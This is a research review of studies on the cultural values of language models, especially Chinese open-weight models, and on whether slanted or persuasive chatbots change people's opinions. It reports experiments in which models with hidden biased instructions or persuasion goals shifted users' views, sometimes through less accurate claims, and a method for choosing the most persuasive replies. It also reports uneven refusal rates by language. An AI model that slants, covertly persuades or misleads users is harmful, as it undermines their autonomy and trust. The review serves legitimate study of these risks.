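Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found that training models on survey answers made them match real respondents more closely, but also made the answers each model gave for people from different countries much more alike. They trained six small open-weight models on World Values Survey responses, then asked each one to answer as particular people from 14 countries, described by details such as age, sex and social class. Training raised the match with real respondents by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. On a measure of how much answers differ between countries, real people score 37.9. The models scored between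 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

One question asks how often people attend religious services. The most common of its seven possible answers accounts for 39% of real responses, but the trained models gave it far more often. One version of Qwen 3 instead converged on an answer that only 6% of people choose, so a trained model can also exaggerate a minority view. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and trained them on only 20 people per country. Larger models with more data might keep more variety.

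### National models compared with people's own answers

A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries' scores on a set of cultural dimensions. When given no instruction about culture, five models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest, and DeepSeek's models were the furthest from China, by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. Negru and colleagues concluded that origin does predict a model's values, though DeepSeek was a partial exception in their study.

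Re3Culture, a dataset from October 2026, allows a more direct test of regional models. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each person completed two standard values questionnaires. Participants answered concrete questions, such as whether someone should avoid the spotlight, and ranked the values behind their answers.

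The researchers compared these answers with three groups of models:

- general models, including versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen
- regional models, namely two Japanese ones, two South Korean ones and the Qwen-based SEA-LION v4.5
- 22 copies of a Qwen model that the researchers had each trained on material about one of the four countries.

Random samples of the community's own members came closest on average, ahead of all three groups of models by a substantial margin. Yao and colleagues don't say which group of models did best. All three improved when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the culture, which costs a government nothing. This agrees with earlier work on GPT models. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that their answers favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that naming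 a country in the prompt partly reduced this bias. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), naming the country improved the fit of later GPT versions for 71 to 81% of countries.

The human samples had an advantage because the researchers drew them from the target group itself. A sample of the Japanese participants, for example, was compared with the full Japanese group, whose result included that sample's own answers. A separate set of Japanese participants would have been a stricter comparison and would probably have reduced the models' disadvantage. The study also didn't test SEA-LION against the Qwen model it was built on, so it can't show what Singapore's training changed.

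Some of the 22 adapted models had learned each country's most common survey answer, so they would treat an answer chosen by, for example, 60% of people as if everyone had chosen it. More generally, the simulated people varied less than the real ones.

A model that scores well on a values questionnaire may not fit local values much better in conversation. Yao and colleagues used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also put more weight on conformity than on independence in questions about law and rights, but did the reverse in questions about personal life choices. Telling models to answer as members of the culture improved some questionnaire results but did not consistently improve their answers to concrete questions.

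### Scores that move with the question

A ministry comparing two models also needs to know whether their measured values are stable. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, many of them Russian, on 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. One set contrasts religious with secular values, and the other contrasts obedience with personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its choices that favour secular values or personal freedom.

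The role a model played affected the models' ranking more than the topic, the language or the randomness of the output did. Models chose the secular or freer option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57.3% of the time when acting as a user's agent. A-vibe, a Russian model, moved by half the scale on religious questions. Translating the scenarios into Russian moved the average score by only 3 to 4 points out of 100.

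The models' rankings varied less across the four roles than their scores did. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, is 1 when the rankings are identical and would average 0.25 for four random rankings. It was 0.74 for obedience and 0.51 for religion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, while some models in the middle of the ranking moved by 9 to 14 places.

Didenko and colleagues used a single prompt template, so they didn't test whether rewording a question changes the result. They also kept the two options in a fixed order. Where they could identify the secular or freer option automatically, it came second 91.5% of the time, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look very liberal. No people took the test, so it can't show whether YandexGPT is closer to Russians' values than Claude is.

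Other researchers have varied the wording, with mixed results. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* averaged ten versions of its prompt and saw no systematic effect. But *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that a change of tone alone could move a model by up to 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their average survey answers. Some countries are about that far apart. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questions whether cultural fit is a stable property of a model or mostly a product of how researchers ask.

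The finding that models generally lean towards Western values is fairly secure, since it appeared again in the tests that varied the tone. A claim that a national model is slightly closer to its country's values than a foreign one is much weaker. To support it, a developer would have to ask both models the same questions in many wordings and show that the answers differ more between models than between wordings.

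### Whose values count

Even a stable test must specify whose values count as local, because people within a country may disagree almost as much as countries do. On one questionnaire in Re3Culture, the average difference between demographic groups in the same country was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between countries. When models answered as members of a culture, their answers were usually closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. For Singapore, their answers were closer to those of the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. A model's national score could therefore improve while its fit with some citizens' values gets worse.

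Yao and colleagues also asked participants what they personally valued and what they thought their community valued. The two sets of answers differed, and the models were nearly always closer to the second. A model may therefore learn what a country's people believe their community values, including norms that many of them privately reject. Officials who write down "national values" from general impressions could easily make the same mistake.

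*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to models in the country's national languages. The differences between the models' German and French answers didn't follow the voting differences between German- and French-speaking cantons, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate link. Refusals also varied by language. When the questions included more background, Grok refused to answer 50 to 73% of them in French and 22 to 27% in German.

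A government can choose the values a model should fit without asking the population. China's rules require models to uphold the Party's official list of values, and a model could comply fully while giving answers that most Chinese people disagree with on a subject the list covers. TAIDE's "Taiwanese values" are undefined, so nobody can check whose values the developers meant.

Surveys are a better starting point, but they are least reliable where governments punish criticism. Suppose the statement with 60% agreement is "the government respects citizens' rights", and a third of those who agree do so only out of fear. Only 40% of respondents believe it. Model A's answer would then match only a minority's view, and Model B would overstate real support by 20 points.

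Even an accurate survey of local values doesn't establish what a public chatbot should say. If 60% of a country would deny a minority equal rights, a model that always gives the majority view would present that as the nation's position, and a model that gives each view in proportion to its support would repeat it to three users in five. A model could instead describe the disagreement and explain each side's reasons, but a test that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" would give that answer no credit.

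## Experiments on whether a slanted model changes opinions

Researchers have tested whether slanted answers convince people by randomly assigning participants to different models and comparing their opinions afterwards. Most of these experiments use models instructed to persuade. A downloaded Qwen or DeepSeek model has no such instruction, and its slant usually lies in how it frames a subject or what it leaves out. The few experiments in which a model simply presents a subject from one side are therefore closer to how Chinese open models behave.

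### Ordinary questions to a biased model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, split about evenly between Republicans and Democrats. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The neutral version was the control, and the researchers did not tell participants that a model might be biased.

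In one task, participants learned about two fairly obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They mostly used the model like a search engine, with about 81% first asking what the topic was and about 6% wanting the model's opinion. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction as Democrats who used the neutral model. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model raised those odds about fourfold in both parties. The liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one on these topics, probably because the neutral model also moved people in a liberal direction.

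In the other task, participants divided a city's money among four services, asked the model for feedback and then revised their budgets. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

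The biased models used mostly the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different aspects of each subject. The conservative model, for example, talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A model that discusses Xinjiang mainly in terms of economic development is slanted in a similar way. About 54% of the participants with a biased model noticed the bias. Their opinions changed about as much as those of participants who did not notice it, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

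Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations. They also gave the models a strong, consistent bias on the subjects participants had to discuss, whereas someone using a Chinese model may never raise a subject on which it is slanted.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested framing without conversation in a larger experiment. The 2,004 participants viewed mock search results on publicly debated topics, with or without an AI-generated summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its stance than those who saw none. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Slanted text may therefore influence people who didn't ask for it. Neither experiment tested refusal or complete omission, which could leave people uninformed without changing their opinions.

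### Models told to persuade

The largest experiments concern deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models were told to persuade people of a particular position, and the comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

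The models included several versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, but the researchers chose which side each one argued, so the results don't measure the effect of the views that Alibaba trained into Qwen. They are more informative about what other people could do with open weights. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to choose among replies from the small Llama 3.1 8B. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could use the same method with a Chinese or an American model to promote any cause.

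The most persuasive models made many factual claims, which were often less accurate. Conversation also worked better than a written message. Judging from the differences Hackenburg and colleagues report, a 200-word persuasive text by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved readers by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than most people would spend on a passing question about Taiwan.

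In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real election campaigns. In the United States, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, Czarnek told Science in Poland, and the pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. These shifts are small, but roughly four times as large as the effects earlier research measured for traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

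Fewer people changed how they intended to vote. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump one. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where support for a candidate was 6 to 10 points higher among people who talked to that candidate's chatbot than among those who talked to the rival's. Because the two chatbots pushed in opposite directions, this difference overstates the effect of a single chatbot. About a third of the persuasive effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the *Nature* paper.

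### A Chinese label on an American model

People might resist a model if they know it comes from a rival country. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models …*, tested this with 403 American adults in April 2026. They introduced a chatbot either as "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or as "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were really GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's position on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

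Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference. The researchers kept only people who could recall the chatbot's name and country, so the result can't be explained by people missing the label. The Chinese label made people slightly less likely to see the chatbot as honest and well-meaning before they talked to it, but they considered it just as competent.

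The comparison between labels is more reliable than the 10-point shift. Every participant had a conversation, so some of the shift could be the tendency of people with extreme first answers to give more moderate ones the second time. The evidence that the label made no difference was weaker for surveillance than for social media. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst measured opinions only straight after the conversation, and they didn't ask about China. An American might accept a Chinese chatbot's argument about domestic surveillance but become suspicious if it defended Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

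Their result is still relevant to a plan American officials discussed in November 2026, which would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A label might influence which product people choose, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to protect people already using the product.

### How often people ask about politics

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections covering 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, a collection from free ChatGPT services, and in 3.9% of those from a website for comparing models. The figure was 18.7% for conversations that users chose to share publicly, probably because people like to share political exchanges. None of the collections is a representative sample of AI users.

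Zu defines politics broadly enough to include help with government forms. In WildChat, only 4.8% of the political conversations were about elections and voting. Across all three collections, 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9% expressed an opinion or argued. Most people who raise politics therefore behave more like Fisher and colleagues' participants, who asked what covenant marriage was, than like people looking for the kind of debate that Hackenburg and colleagues staged.

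Political questions may be rarer still among users of open-weight models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, found that roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens from open models, with programming second. For Chinese open models, roleplay made up about 33%, and programming and technology together 39%. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that use varied by model family. In the traffic it could classify, professional services dominated Qwen's use and content marketing dominated Kimi's, while DeepSeek's was mostly technology development and a combined knowledge and translation category.

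Token shares understate how often people ask short questions, because one programming session can use as many tokens as hundreds of questions about history. Even so, these figures suggest that most work done with Chinese open models gives users little reason to ask about Tibet.

### From users to changed opinions

The calculation below covers a year's use of a hypothetical English-language assistant built on a Chinese open model. It counts each slanted answer as reaching a different person.

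| Step | Number used | Basis | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | Assumed | 10 million people |
| Conversations per user | 100 | Assumed | 1 billion conversations |
| Share about politics | 3.3% | Zu, WildChat | 33 million |
| Share of those on subjects where Beijing has an official position | 2% | Assumed | 660,000 |
| Share of those with an answer that uses official framing | 6% | Yang and colleagues, English, rounded | 39,600 |
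| Share of those readers who change their minds | 2% | Assumed, from Lin and colleagues' American results | 792 |
| Share of changes that last a month | One third | Assumed, from the same experiments | 264 |

This gives 264 lasting changes of opinion among 10 million people. The three numbers taken or adapted from experiments only roughly match this case. Yang and colleagues tested small models, including two non-Chinese ones, mostly with politically sensitive pictures. Lin and colleagues studied chatbots meant to win votes. People may also have firmer opinions about Trump than about Xinjiang, so 2% could be too low for an unfamiliar subject.

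Doubling any number in the chain doubles the result, so the most important number is the one with the widest range of plausible values. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Number varied | Low and high values | Lasting changes of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Share about politics | 2.3% and 5.8% | 184 to 464 |
| Share on subjects where Beijing has an official position | 0.2% and 20% | 26 to 2,640 |
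| Share with a slanted answer | 6% and 53% | 264 to 2,332 |
| Share who change their minds | 1% and 10% | 132 to 1,320 |

The range for politics comes from Zu's figures for North America and sub-Saharan Africa. The 53% is the Chinese chatbots' failure rate in NewsGuard's audit of pro-China falsehoods, as reported in Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). That rate is too high to use for ordinary questions. The other two ranges are assumptions.

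The largest source of uncertainty is the share of political questions that touch on Beijing's positions, for which the high estimate is 100 times the low one. This share also has the least evidence behind it, because Zu sorted conversations by subject and not by the country under discussion. It might be far higher in Taipei than in Ohio. The estimated number of lasting changes in opinion runs from about 9, with all four numbers set low, to about 205,000, or 2% of the users, with all four set high. Better persuasion experiments would narrow that range only a little unless researchers also found out what people ask.

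### Small effects and other sources

Small effects could still add up. If 500 million people used such assistants instead of 10 million, the first calculation would give about 13,000 lasting changes, all in Beijing's favour. Advertisements from rival campaigns partly cancel out, but few people are trying to persuade the public of the opposite view of Tibet. The experiments also measure only one or two encounters, while a person may use the same assistant for years. Slanted television offers a precedent. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. However, those viewers regularly watched political news, which few people get from a coding assistant.

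The calculation also leaves out official vocabulary in everyday texts and the effects of biased decision models, which can do harm without changing anyone's mind.

However, people can check an answer, ignore it or ask another model. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main limit on AI persuasion may be that few people will choose to discuss politics at length with a chatbot when nobody is paying them. PsyPost reports that Zhongren Chen of Yale University and colleagues ran an experiment on immigration attitudes with 5,150 people and also examined how hard it is to get voters to engage. Someone who distrusts Chinese technology may never open a Chinese chatbot. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst couldn't measure this avoidance because they assigned each participant a chatbot.

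Distrust can also make an argument less persuasive after a conversation begins. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning helped protect participants who read it before talking to a model that tried to change their views. This is consistent with the result for the Chinese label, because a company's nationality is not a warning about persuasion. But a warning is most likely to help people who expect an argument, and a user who asks for a summary of Taiwan's history has no particular reason to expect one.

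Other sources of information give people less protection from a slanted model where those sources are scarce. Zu found that political content made up 4.0% of conversations in authoritarian countries and 3.1% in democratic ones, and suggests that people may turn to AI when reliable information is hard to get or censored. Another possible explanation is that AI users in authoritarian countries are unusually interested in politics. If Zu's explanation is right, people who ask more about politics have fewer ways to check the answers. The argument about other sources is therefore strongest for wealthy democracies, where most of these experiments took place.

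No published field study appears to have examined whether a foreign open model has changed public opinion anywhere, and none of the experiments measured how a Chinese model's own slant affects its readers. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers an assistant built on either DeepSeek's R1 or a version retrained to remove its slant, letting them use it as they liked for several months, and then asking both groups for their opinions on China and on unrelated subjects. With the volunteers' consent, researchers could also check their questions to see how often anyone raised a subject on which the two versions differ.
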